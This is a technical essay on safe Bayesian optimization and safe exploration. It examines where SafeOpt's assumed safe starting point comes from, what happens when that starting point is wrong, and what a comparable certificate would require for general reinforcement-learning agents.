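# Where a known safe starting point could come from for general learning agents

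## What a safe starting point is in safe Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization methods look for the best setting of a system when only a limited number of trials is practical. An engineer tuning a drone's flight controller, or a clinician choosing a pattern of electrical stimulation for an injured spinal cord, has many possible settings and no formula that links a setting to its result. The methods fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to choose the next setting to try, and repeat with the new result included. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires every trial, including one made only to learn something, to keep the result above a fixed safety limit.

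The condition makes the first trial a problem. Without data, the model gives no reason to prefer one setting to another, and a bad guess may wreck the drone or hurt the patient. Safe Bayesian optimization leaves this problem to the user, who supplies one or more settings already known to be safe. The algorithm then explores outward from them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, lists this initial safe set as "one key assumption" of the approach.

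A setting supplied in this way is a safe seed. It comes with a certificate, meaning a claim that something is safe, together with the evidence for the claim and the situations it covers. A general learning agent, which learns to act across many tasks and surroundings instead of tuning a few numbers, would need a substitute for the seed before it could explore with a comparable guarantee. Safe Bayesian optimization is the easiest place to see what that substitute would have to provide, because there one can compute how far the certificate extends and trace what happens when it is wrong. Its standard algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

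### Estimates, error bands and a limit on change

The true result of setting x is f(x), and D is the finite set of available settings. A trial at x returns f(x) plus random noise. A setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold. In the original SafeOpt, a single function measures both how good and how safe a setting is. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm so that separate functions can measure safety. This matters in robotics, where a controller may track its target well on average and still overshoot a physical limit.

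The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point, including points nobody has tried. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how strongly the results at two settings go together. Neighbouring settings get a high value and distant ones a value near zero. Starting from a prior mean of zero, the formulas after a batch of trials with results y are

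μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x)

where K holds the kernel values between the settings already tried, k(x) those between x and the tried settings, I is the identity matrix and v is the variance of the noise. The uncertainty at x begins at k(x, x), and the data subtract from it according to how closely x resembles something already tried.

For example, suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and a single trial returns 1. At the tried setting, the estimate becomes 0.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. At a setting whose kernel value with the tried one is 0.5, the estimate is about 0.5 and the standard deviation is still 0.87. A band of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate runs from 0.79 to 1.19 at the first setting and from −1.24 to 2.23 at the second. If the safety threshold is 0, the trial gives good evidence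 that the first setting is safe but almost none about the second.

Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the band in a way that isn't safe. A common rule, GP-UCB, tries the setting with the highest upper edge, μ(x) plus a multiple of σ(x), so it favors settings with uncertain results. This is efficient when a bad result only wastes a trial. When Sui and colleagues ran GP-UCB on problems with a safety threshold, it quickly crossed the threshold.

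SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function f can change. For any two settings x and x′, f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most L times the distance d(x, x′). The Gaussian process gives a lower bound on f at a tried setting, and L determines how far from that setting f is still guaranteed to stay above h.

### SafeOpt, round by round

The algorithm takes as input the set D, the Gaussian process prior, the constant L, the threshold h and the seed set S0. For each setting x, it keeps an interval C_t(x) that should contain f(x), with lower end ℓ_t(x) and upper end u_t(x). In every round it computes a new band from the Gaussian process, μ(x) ± √β_t · σ(x), and intersects it with the previous interval, so the intervals never widen. A larger β_t makes the band wider and the algorithm more cautious.

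From these intervals SafeOpt builds its safe set:

S_t = {x′ ∈ D : some x ∈ S_(t−1) has ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h}

A new setting x′ joins the safe set if a setting x already in the set is close enough to x′, and has a high enough guaranteed value, that the function cannot fall below h between x and x′.

Inside the safe set, the algorithm considers only expanders and maximizers. Expanders are safe settings that might enlarge the safe set, because if the true value at x were as high as u_t(x), at least one new setting would pass the test above. Maximizers are safe settings that might turn out to be the best, because the upper end of their interval is no lower than the highest lower end in the safe set. SafeOpt next tries whichever expander or maximizer has the widest interval. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler method that always chose the most promising safe setting. In some runs it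 got stuck at a local optimum because it never tried the mediocre settings near the edge of the safe set that would have enlarged the set.

If h = 0, L = 2 and there is no noise, a trial at the seed that returns 1 expands the safe set to every setting within a distance of 0.5. The function can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot drop below 0 within that radius. In general, the radius is the margin above the threshold divided by L. If the trial had returned 0, the radius would be 0. The seed would still be safe, but the trial would not establish that any other setting is safe. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for settings made up of on-off switches, with distance counted as the number of switches that differ.

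How far the safe set grows next depends on the function's value at the edge of the circle. If a setting at distance 0.5 has the value 0.6, it certifies settings up to 0.3 farther out, and the safe set now reaches 0.8 from the seed. If the function has dropped at the full permitted rate, the value at the edge is exactly 0 and the safe set stops growing in that direction. A useful seed therefore needs a margin above the safety threshold, because a barely acceptable one certifies very little around it, even if the seed itself is certain to be safe.

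Before the first measurement, SafeOpt assumes no safety margin at the seed. The pseudocode sets the seed's initial interval to [h, ∞), so its lower end is h. With h in place of ℓ_t(x), only a setting at distance zero passes the test, so the first safe set is S0 itself. The user's promise therefore only justifies trying the seed, and the algorithm needs measurements before it can try anything else.

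Sui and colleagues capture the furthest extent of this process in what they call the reachability operator:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x ∈ D : some x′ ∈ S has f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h}

Here ε is the accuracy to which noisy trials can determine f. With ε = 0.2, the seed in the example certifies a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from S0, until nothing new appears gives the safely reachable set, which contains everything that stepwise reasoning from the seed can show to be safe. An algorithm that learns f only to within ε cannot certify anything outside this set. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting in the reachable set rather than the best setting in D.

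Two later papers still grow the safe set from a seed that the user supplies, but they define reachability differently. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the Lipschitz constant L and ordinary distance with quantities derived from the kernel. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) drops the separate Lipschitz constant and defines reachability through the Gaussian process alone.

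### What the theorem assumes

SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies f(x_t) ≥ h, where the user chooses the permitted failure probability δ. With the same probability, the setting it recommends after a finite number of rounds has a value within ε of the best in the reachable set. Sui and colleagues give a bound on the number of rounds, which grows as the reachable set gets larger or ε gets smaller.

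In return the theorem makes these assumptions:

- f obeys the Lipschitz condition with the constant L given to the algorithm.
- The squared norm of f in the function space that belongs to the kernel is at most B. The norm measures how irregular f is by the kernel's standards.
- The noise has mean zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and stays within a fixed bound.
- The band is wide enough: β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ), where γ_t is the most information that t trials could yield about f.
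- S0 is not empty, and f(x) ≥ h for every x in S0.

The assumptions about f are hard to check in practice. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that SafeOpt's guarantee depends on correctly set parameters, and Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, write that a tight bound on the norm is notoriously difficult to obtain. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong Lipschitz constant can lead to unsafe trials. In the worked example, if the true constant is 4 but the user entered 2, the algorithm still certifies a radius of 0.5 around the seed, even though the function may have fallen to −1 at that distance. Starting from a genuinely safe seed does not prevent this error, because the error is in the rule for moving away from the seed.

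The assumption about S0 is different because it concerns the value of f at particular settings, and the algorithm has no data on them when it starts. The theorem's probability applies only to runs that start from a safe seed, so δ does not cover the chance that the seed is unsafe. A user who is only 95 percent sure that a single seed is safe cannot be more than 95 percent confident that the run will be safe, however small δ is, because the first trial takes place at the seed.

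The 2015 paper is also inconsistent about what the seed set S0 must be. The prose that introduces S0 requires a set containing "at least one safe decision", while Theorem 1 requires every element to be safe. A set with one safe and one unsafe setting meets the first requirement but not the second. The difference matters because the pseudocode treats all elements of S0 alike, so it gives the unsafe setting the same opening interval as the safe one and may well try it in the first round. Later papers use the theorem's requirement. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Tokmak and colleagues both require every element to satisfy every constraint, and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) requires S0 to be non-empty and lie inside the truly safe set.

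### What a false seed does

Suppose the user is mistaken and a seed is unsafe. Sui and colleagues' theorem excludes this case, and they do not analyse it, so what follows is only a reading of their pseudocode.

The algorithm sets C_0(x) to [h, ∞) for every x in S0, then updates the interval in each round by intersecting it with the latest band from the Gaussian process. Intersection cannot extend an interval, so no later interval at a seed point can reach below h. As long as the interval is not empty, its lower end is at least h, so the seed point passes the safety test at distance zero and stays in the safe set regardless of later measurements.

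Let h = 0 again, and let the seed's true value be −1. If a noisy trial gives a band from −1.5 to 0.4, the intersection is [0, 0.4]. The algorithm has discarded the part of the band that contains the true value and kept only the values at which the seed would be safe, as the user claimed. The seed may still qualify as an expander or a maximizer. If it does, the algorithm can try it again, and each such trial is another violation.

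If further trials narrow the band to between −1.3 and −0.7, it lies wholly below h and the intersection is empty. The data have then refuted the user's claim. The next steps need the smallest element of the interval, and an empty interval has none, so the algorithm is undefined from here on and a program's behaviour depends on its implementation. A program that stores the two ends separately would hold a lower end of 0 and an upper end of −0.7. The seed would remain in the safe set but would qualify neither as an expander nor as a maximizer, and if it were the only seed, the program would halt with nothing left to try. A program that follows the mathematical convention that the minimum of an empty set is +∞ would do something much worse. It would have an infinite lower bound at the seed, so every setting in D would pass the safety test and the program could try any of them.

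As long as the bands contain the truth, a false seed does harm only through trials at the seed itself. The lower edge of its band stays below h, so its certified radius stays at zero and it cannot be used to certify neighbouring points as safe. Trials at the seed may still be enough to cause serious harm. For example, a drone could crash on its first flight, even if the model would have learned by the fifth that the seed was unsafe.

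The seed stays in the safe set by design. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the opening interval keeps the seeds safe according to the model after further observations, and that their proofs need a safe set that never shrinks. Their experiments used a simpler version without a Lipschitz constant, in which each round's safe set is the union of S0 and all settings whose lower edge is above the threshold. This version no longer intersects the bands with older ones, so empty intervals cannot occur, but the union keeps the seed in the set even when its own band has fallen below the threshold. Bottero and colleagues also carry every earlier safe set forward into the next.

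Tokmak and colleagues recompute the safe set from the data in each round without adding S0 back, so a seed drops out if its measured lower bound falls below the threshold. The algorithm stops if no candidates remain. If a seed was wrongly assumed to be safe, this is better than continuing to treat it as safe. But the algorithm takes its first measurement at a seed before it has computed any safe set, and the safety theorem covers the trials from the second onward, so the safety of the first trial still depends entirely on the user being right about the seed.

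### Where the seeds came from

In the published experiments, the researchers knew or had good reason to believe that the seed was safe, but some had much stronger reasons than others.

The strongest guarantees that a starting point is safe are in the synthetic tests of Sui and colleagues. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process, laid each out on a grid of 50 by 50 points, and started SafeOpt from 100 random points on each function, all with true values above the safety threshold. They could pick such points because they had generated the functions. This is a sound way to test whether SafeOpt explores as the theory predicts, but it does not show how to find a safe starting point for an unknown function.

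The film experiment used MovieLens-100k, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, with the mean rating as the threshold. In the run that Sui and colleagues describe in detail, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had already rated 5, the top mark. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was a film rated below it. The certificate for the seed is the user's own past rating of the same film, which is very direct evidence.

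The spinal cord therapy experiment used 351 recorded stimulations of injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations. The aim was strong muscle activity in the lower limbs, and the response had to stay above a limit because bad configurations are often painful and set back rehabilitation. Here too, researchers had already measured the response to any starting configuration taken from the dataset, but a clinician would not have that record for a new patient.

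Berkenkamp and colleagues write that safe initial parameters with poor performance can often come "from a simulation or domain knowledge". Relying on a simulator raises its own questions. They ran their experiments on a small commercial quadrotor. In the first, the drone had five seconds per trial to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm tuned two controller parameters. It started from (−0.4, −0.4), where the drone flew badly but stably. Lowering the values further made the drone unstable, and the search range also included positive values that were certain to cause a crash. After 30 trials, the algorithm had found a much better controller without testing any below the safety threshold.

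In that experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the safety threshold relative to the starting controller, to exclude settings that performed significantly worse. The starting controller therefore counted as safe by definition. This is a reasonable choice when people already tolerate a machine's current behaviour, but it assumes that the drone's existing way of flying was good enough, which the algorithm cannot check.

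Papers from 2026 still assume a safe seed. Tokmak and colleagues tuned a controller for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm keeps balanced upright, and gave their algorithm one safe pair of parameters, (0.23, 0.40). The algorithm improved the controller over twenty iterations without a safety violation. Uchida and colleagues, whose method is evolutionary rather than Bayesian, include safe seeds in their definition of the problem.

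Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, are more explicit about where the safe starting point comes from. They tune antennas in mobile networks, where evaluating a single setting can take a day, and they rely on experts who know from current deployment practice which settings keep users connected. However, they tested their method only in simulation, drawing ten starting points per network at random from a range already known to be safe. Their experiments therefore didn't test the assumption that expert knowledge can supply a safe starting point in a live network.

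Some methods depend even more on the seed set. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) propose an algorithm that runs only random trials inside the seed set during its first phase, then moves beyond it. The seeds for this algorithm must be safe and also varied enough for the model to learn what it needs about the rest of the domain.

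### Safe settings that stay out of reach

Even when the seed is in fact safe by a comfortable margin, the algorithm can't reach some safe settings, possibly including the best one. This is usually because unsafe settings separate them from the seed.

With a Lipschitz constant, the barrier is strict. In one dimension, suppose an unsafe setting z lies between a safe setting x′ and a more distant setting x. Because f(z) is below h, the Lipschitz condition implies that f(x′) exceeds h by less than L · d(x′, z). To certify x, f(x′) would have to exceed h by at least L · d(x′, x), which is more. So neither x′ nor any other setting on the same side of z as x′ can certify x.

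For example, suppose h = 0 and L = 2, and the seed is at position 0 with a value of 1. The function dips to −0.1 at position 1 and climbs to its maximum of 1.8 at position 2. Certifying position 2 from position 0 would require a value of at least 4 at the seed, but the dip at position 1 means that the seed's value cannot be above 1.9. Repeating the trials would not help, because even with exact values, the set of settings that SafeOpt can certify ends before the dip. With two or more parameters, there may be a safe path around the dip, which the algorithm can follow one certified step at a time.

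This argument does not strictly apply to versions that rely on the Gaussian process alone, since they can certify any setting whose lower edge is above h. The result is usually the same, however. Far from the data, the band returns to its original width, which usually puts the lower edge below the threshold, so the setting cannot be tried. The band had begun to widen in this way at the half-related setting in the earlier example, where the lower edge was −1.24. Castell Blasco and Bouton note that a small or badly placed seed can leave the search stuck at a local optimum. In one of their runs, data from a similar antenna opened three separate safe regions, but this requires evidence from a second system and some reason to think the two are alike.

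The seed therefore affects where the search ends as well as where it begins. Two engineers can run SafeOpt on the same machine from safe seeds in different regions, meet every assumption of the theorem, and finish with different controllers, one far worse than the other. Neither could tell from their own run that a better region existed.

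## What would have to be certified for a general learning agent

SafeOpt's seed can be a single point because a trial doesn't change the problem. When an engineer tests several pairs of controller parameters, for example, each pair gives the same result regardless of which pairs were tested before it. Sui and colleagues study only this case because it allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than problems in which each choice affects the next.

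A general learning agent faces the harder problem because each action affects which situation it will be in next. The harm from a bad choice may come many steps later, when it is too late to prevent it. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of reaching each state after each action, and a reward for every step. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

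The drone controller in the earlier experiments was already a policy in this sense, because it turned measurements of the drone's motion into commands. The researchers could treat it as a mere setting because every trial was the same five-second task and they could summarize each flight in a few numbers. An agent that works on varied tasks without being reset has no such standard trial.

### Settings, actions, states and policies

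In SafeOpt only a setting can be safe, but in an MDP an action, a state or a policy can be. A certificate for one of these three doesn't automatically cover the other two.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. At first the pilot keeps it low enough that it would land safely if shut down. Shutting it down at fifty metres would destroy it, so a certificate for an action has to name the states in which the action is safe.

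A state can also be within every safety limit and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car ten metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every policy the agent runs while learning to respect the limits indefinitely, so halting just before an unsafe state is not enough.

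Even a certificate for a particular action in a particular state may not guarantee safety. In a small example from Moldovan and Abbeel, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same intermediate state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, meaning that the agent can return to its starting point with at least that probability. Under the other, the agent is certain to end up in a state it can never leave. The outcome depends on what the agent does next and how often, so Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies rather than of individual states or actions.

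A seed made of state-action pairs can still work in simpler problems. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends SafeOpt's approach to MDPs with finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from points already known to be safe and also checks whether the agent can recover from the states it visits. The test case is a rover exploring an unknown map. SafeMDP's starting set is the closest counterpart to SafeOpt's seed, but the method depends on each action always having the same result in a given state.

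A policy is much harder to certify by trial than a setting, such as a pair of controller parameters. One flight on the standard task tests the parameters on everything the task requires. A year of good behaviour tests a policy only in the states the agent encountered that year, but the policy also determines what the agent does in every other state.

### Harm without a meter, options without a distance

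SafeOpt expands from its seed by measuring the margin above the safety threshold. For an agent that might cause a catastrophe, people usually can't measure such a margin. They can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*). If an agent gets through 100 independent trials without a catastrophe, the true probability per trial could still be almost 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The record also doesn't show which trials were close calls.

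Some harms never enter the record because nobody specified them. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that a designer's real objective is hard to specify precisely, so an agent can score well on the stated objective and still do damage. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a worst-case result for an agent that cannot learn its true objective. If the agent must make an irreversible decision early, no policy can guarantee more than half of the attainable value. For example, suppose one of two doors is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent cannot go back after choosing. If it always picks the same door, it may get 0. Tossing a coin gives an expected value of one half whichever door is worth 1.

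SafeOpt also relies on a distance between settings, and policies have no obvious equivalent. Changing a policy's action in a single state may make no difference, or it may send the agent into a trap. Plaut and colleagues use distances between states instead, and they list the need to compute these distances perfectly as a limitation of their method.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Even a cleverer learner than SafeOpt would need a seed, as Plaut and colleagues show with what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In it, an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

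*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an earlier version, which it credits to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. In environment μ₁, action α leads to a reward of 0 on every step and action β to a reward of 1. In μ₂, the actions are swapped. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses α. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would. Over T steps, its expected regret is pT in μ₁ and (1 − p)T in μ₂. These add up to T, so whatever algorithm the agent uses and however long it runs, its expected regret in one of the environments is at least T/2, or half a unit of reward per step.

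The argument needs four premises:

1. Nothing the agent knows in advance distinguishes the two actions.
2. The agent can find out where an action leads only by trying it.
3. The agent can never leave the bad outcome.
4. The agent has to choose one of the two actions.

The fourth premise looks the easiest to reject, since a cautious agent could wait. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent with this option. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy does well at one central input and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

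Suppose that there are T rounds and every input is at distance T from the centre. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might have fallen to 1 − LT. Both fit what the agent knows, and it can't learn which is true by abstaining. If it ever commits, it can lose LT − 1 in a single round. If it never commits, it may miss a reward of 1 in every round. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero in this case.

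Abstaining keeps the agent safe only because the model stipulates that abstaining is safe for every input. This stipulation gives the agent a safe action before learning begins, which is what a safe seed is. Without such an action, an agent may be unable to guarantee that even its first step is safe. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes this point for systems that obey linear equations. To illustrate, suppose the next state is ax + bu, where x is the current state, u is the action, and a and b are unknown. Suppose also that x is now 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. If the agent does nothing (u = 0), the next state is a, which violates the limit if a = 3. Any other action violates it if a = 0 and b = 3/u. The paper therefore assumes a known controller that keeps the system within its limits for an initial period.

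The argument concerns worst-case guarantees. It doesn't show that real environments are full of identical-looking doors. An agent with no certificate might avoid disaster for years, but nobody could guarantee that in advance.

Plaut and colleagues group earlier work by the assumption it makes to avoid the problem. Some work assumes that the agent can recover from any error, which rejects the third premise. Some assumes that the agent has enough prior knowledge, which rejects the first, and some assumes that someone helps the agent, which rejects the second.

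### If errors are recoverable

Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that the agent can make up for any mistake. Some papers assume that the agent is reset to a starting state at regular intervals, and others that it can reach any state from any other. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a weaker condition, called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a while can always regain most of the value by switching to the best one.

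These assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a simulator with a reset button, but they exclude irreversible errors, which no later behaviour can make up for. Where such errors are possible, a guarantee that depends on recovery does not apply.

Another approach is to require only that the agent be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its performance approaches the best still possible from its current position. By this standard, an agent in hell succeeds, because no action there is better than any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the standard is also dangerous to aim for. Their theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and it assumes that the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, every event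 either eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent can't rule out that one more attempt at some course of action would bring maximum reward forever, so it must keep trying everything. If it repeatedly has the chance to destroy itself, it eventually will.

Moldovan and Abbeel don't assume that the environment forgives mistakes. They restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. Let s₀ be a home state and T a random time at which somebody recalls the agent. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

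E_β E[the probability that π_r, starting from the state at time T, reaches s₀] ≥ δ

where the inner average is over the states in which π_o might have left the agent at time T. β is the agent's belief about how the environment works, expressed as probabilities over possible environments, and E_β averages over them. At δ = 0.98, the agent explores only in ways that it believes leave a 98 percent chance of getting home.

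The agent must be able to follow the return policy with what it knows. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the way home goes through the upper passage in one and the lower passage in the other. The agent doesn't know which passage to take, so leaving home is unsafe even though a way home exists in both environments. Planning a return in the average of the possible environments isn't adequate, because the average can make an unsafe policy look safe.

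Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It never accepts an unsafe policy as long as the belief is right, but it rejects some safe ones. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can climb only one level at a time, and if it steps east, it can't return if an unseen square has one of its five possible heights. The true chance of getting back is 0.8, but the stricter condition counts the risk twice.

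Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. They measured how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty in its height map. An unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced it by 3,214. The constrained one reduced it by 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. The ability to return made exploration more productive as well as safer, because a rover stuck in a crater can map very little new terrain.

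Recoverability in this form still requires prior knowledge. The rover's initial belief came from satellite height data with a resolution of one metre, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. If that belief had been badly wrong, the calculated 98 percent would have been unreliable.

The guarantee also weakens over a long journey, because in the pseudocode the agent replans after every step and treats its current position as home. If each of 50 steps carried an independent 2 percent risk of cutting off the way back, the agent would have only about a 36 percent chance of never doing so.

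More recent work tries to learn from experience how likely an agent is to be able to return. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a "Reversibility Shield" that estimates, for each state and action, the discounted probability of getting back to the initial states under a recovery controller. The agent follows its ordinary policy only while this estimate stays above a threshold. Training the estimate, however, requires an oracle to label the states from which the agent cannot return, so the method depends on prior knowledge of where the traps are.

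A certificate of recoverability also covers only the damage that the model's states record. If the rover's state is its position on a map, a rover that crushes a scientific instrument and drives back counts as fully recovered. An office agent that sends a confidential file to a stranger can return to its idle state a second later without undoing the disclosure.

### If the agent knows something in advance

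Prior knowledge can be the exact safety constraint, in which case the agent doesn't have to discover which actions are dangerous. It can also be one policy that is known to be safe.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that acts in repeated episodes and must keep a measured quantity below a limit. If the agent is given a strictly safe policy, one that stays below the limit with room to spare, it can learn without any violations, with arbitrarily high probability. If it knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, the guarantee weakens to a bound on the total violation, even if the environment is the same. A bounded total is acceptable when violations are small and the agent can recover from them, but the bound may still allow a single fatal error.

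*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) likewise states that an agent with no information about its system can't ensure zero violations, and therefore assumes a safe baseline policy. Both papers leave someone else to supply that policy. If the policy isn't safe, the proof doesn't apply, just as SafeOpt's doesn't when its seed is wrongly assumed to be safe.

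A prior can serve as a certificate of safety only if there is evidence that it is right about the dangers. A Bayesian might object that no agent is ever as ignorant as the Heaven or Hell problem requires, because an agent with a prior assigns some probability to every possible environment and will usually find one action more promising. But the more promising action may not be safe. If the agent's prior gives μ₂ a probability of 0.9, it confidently chooses α, and in μ₁ that action takes it to hell. Ebtekar and Cohen make a similar observation about AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over computable environments. Whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior.

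### If someone can help

The remaining assumption is that the agent can learn about an action without trying it. Plaut and colleagues give their agent no prior knowledge of the environment but let it ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. They prove that the agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often.

A mentor who chooses actions needs less knowledge than an overseer who vetoes them, because the mentor in Ebtekar and Cohen's design only has to know one safe action, while an overseer has to recognise every catastrophic action the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, people may never carry out certain dangerous sequences of actions, simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, yet may fail to see the danger if someone proposes them. Copying a competent person can therefore be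 safer than asking that person for approval.

The agent still depends on the mentor being available in time and knowing what to do. Liaw and Plaut point out that having a human supervise every deployed system may be impractical, and that an agent may have to act safely on its own until help arrives. The mentor's knowledge is also limited. A surgeon can certify the next step of a familiar operation, but if the agent has already done something no surgeon would do, the patient may be in a condition the surgeon has never seen.

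A mentor provides the certificate during learning instead of before it. The certificate is still a claim that an action is safe, and it still needs evidence.

### Four questions for a proposed seed

Anyone who offers a starting point for a general learning agent, whatever its source, should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which harm did someone measure?
2. On what evidence does the claim of safety rest?
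3. For which situations does the evidence hold?
4. Can anyone withdraw the certificate if it proves wrong?

For the simulated Mars rover, the answers are unusually clear. The harm is getting stuck, and damage to the rover or its surroundings counts only if it affects the way back. The evidence is terrain heights measured by satellite, a model of their errors, and a rule about which slopes the rover can climb. The certificate holds for one stretch of terrain and a rover that can climb those slopes. If a worn wheel limited the rover to slopes of 3 degrees, the certificate would no longer hold, even though the map would be just as accurate.

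The certificate can also change, because the rover updates its belief after every step and recalculates which moves are safe. In one grid world, a move the agent first ruled out became acceptable once it had seen more of the map. SafeOpt, by contrast, never removes anything from its safe set.

Withdrawing a policy is harder than withdrawing a controller setting. An engineer who learns that a setting is unsafe can leave it out of the next trial, but an agent that learns its policy is unsafe has to act from its current state, which that policy may have led it into. For example, a rover that has driven into a crater it can't climb out of is still stuck after it corrects its map. Withdrawing the policy prevents harm only if the warning comes while the agent can still switch to another safe policy, and that policy must itself be certified for the agent's current state.

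## Demonstrations as a starting point

A demonstration is a record of what a trusted person or system did. Demonstrations are an obvious place to look for a safe starting point, because people have recorded a great deal of driving, flying and surgery, most of which ended well. When no disaster followed, the record is also some evidence that the behavior was safe.

An agent can infer from demonstrations which behaviour is safe and make its own choices within those limits, or it can imitate the demonstrator. An agent that infers limits may do things that no demonstrator did, so its safety certificate depends on assumptions about behaviour that the demonstrations don't show. An agent that imitates doesn't need to know what makes behaviour safe, but it has to copy accurately, even in situations the demonstrator never met.

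### Inferring limits from safe behaviour

One approach infers constraints from what demonstrators avoided. Suppose a driver goes around a field although driving across it would be quicker. If the driver only cared about speed, crossing the field must break some rule. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Using it requires knowing what the demonstrators were trying to minimize and how the system moves.

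Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, also look for constraints that forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided. They point out that many constraints fit the same demonstrations, and that the learned constraint usually forbids everything the expert did not do. A kitchen robot that learned from a cook making sandwiches might learn never to clear the table. They therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules, which together show more of what the rules permit.

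The method of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, works without knowing what the demonstrators wanted. It describes each policy π by a list of feature values f(π). Each value is the expected total of some quantity over time, with later steps counting for less. The method assumes that every demonstrated policy is safe and that each safety constraint is linear in the features:

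φ · f(π) ≤ ξ

The agent knows the features, but neither the weights φ nor the limit ξ.

For example, suppose that one feature measures time at high speed and the other measures hard braking. One driver's policy has the values (2, 4) and another's has (6, 1). Whatever the constraint is, both drivers satisfy it:

2φ₁ + 4φ₂ ≤ ξ

6φ₁ + φ₂ ≤ ξ

Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives 4φ₁ + 2.5φ₂ ≤ ξ, so a policy with the values (4, 2.5) is also safe. The same argument works for any other weighted average, so every point on the line segment between the two demonstrations is safe.

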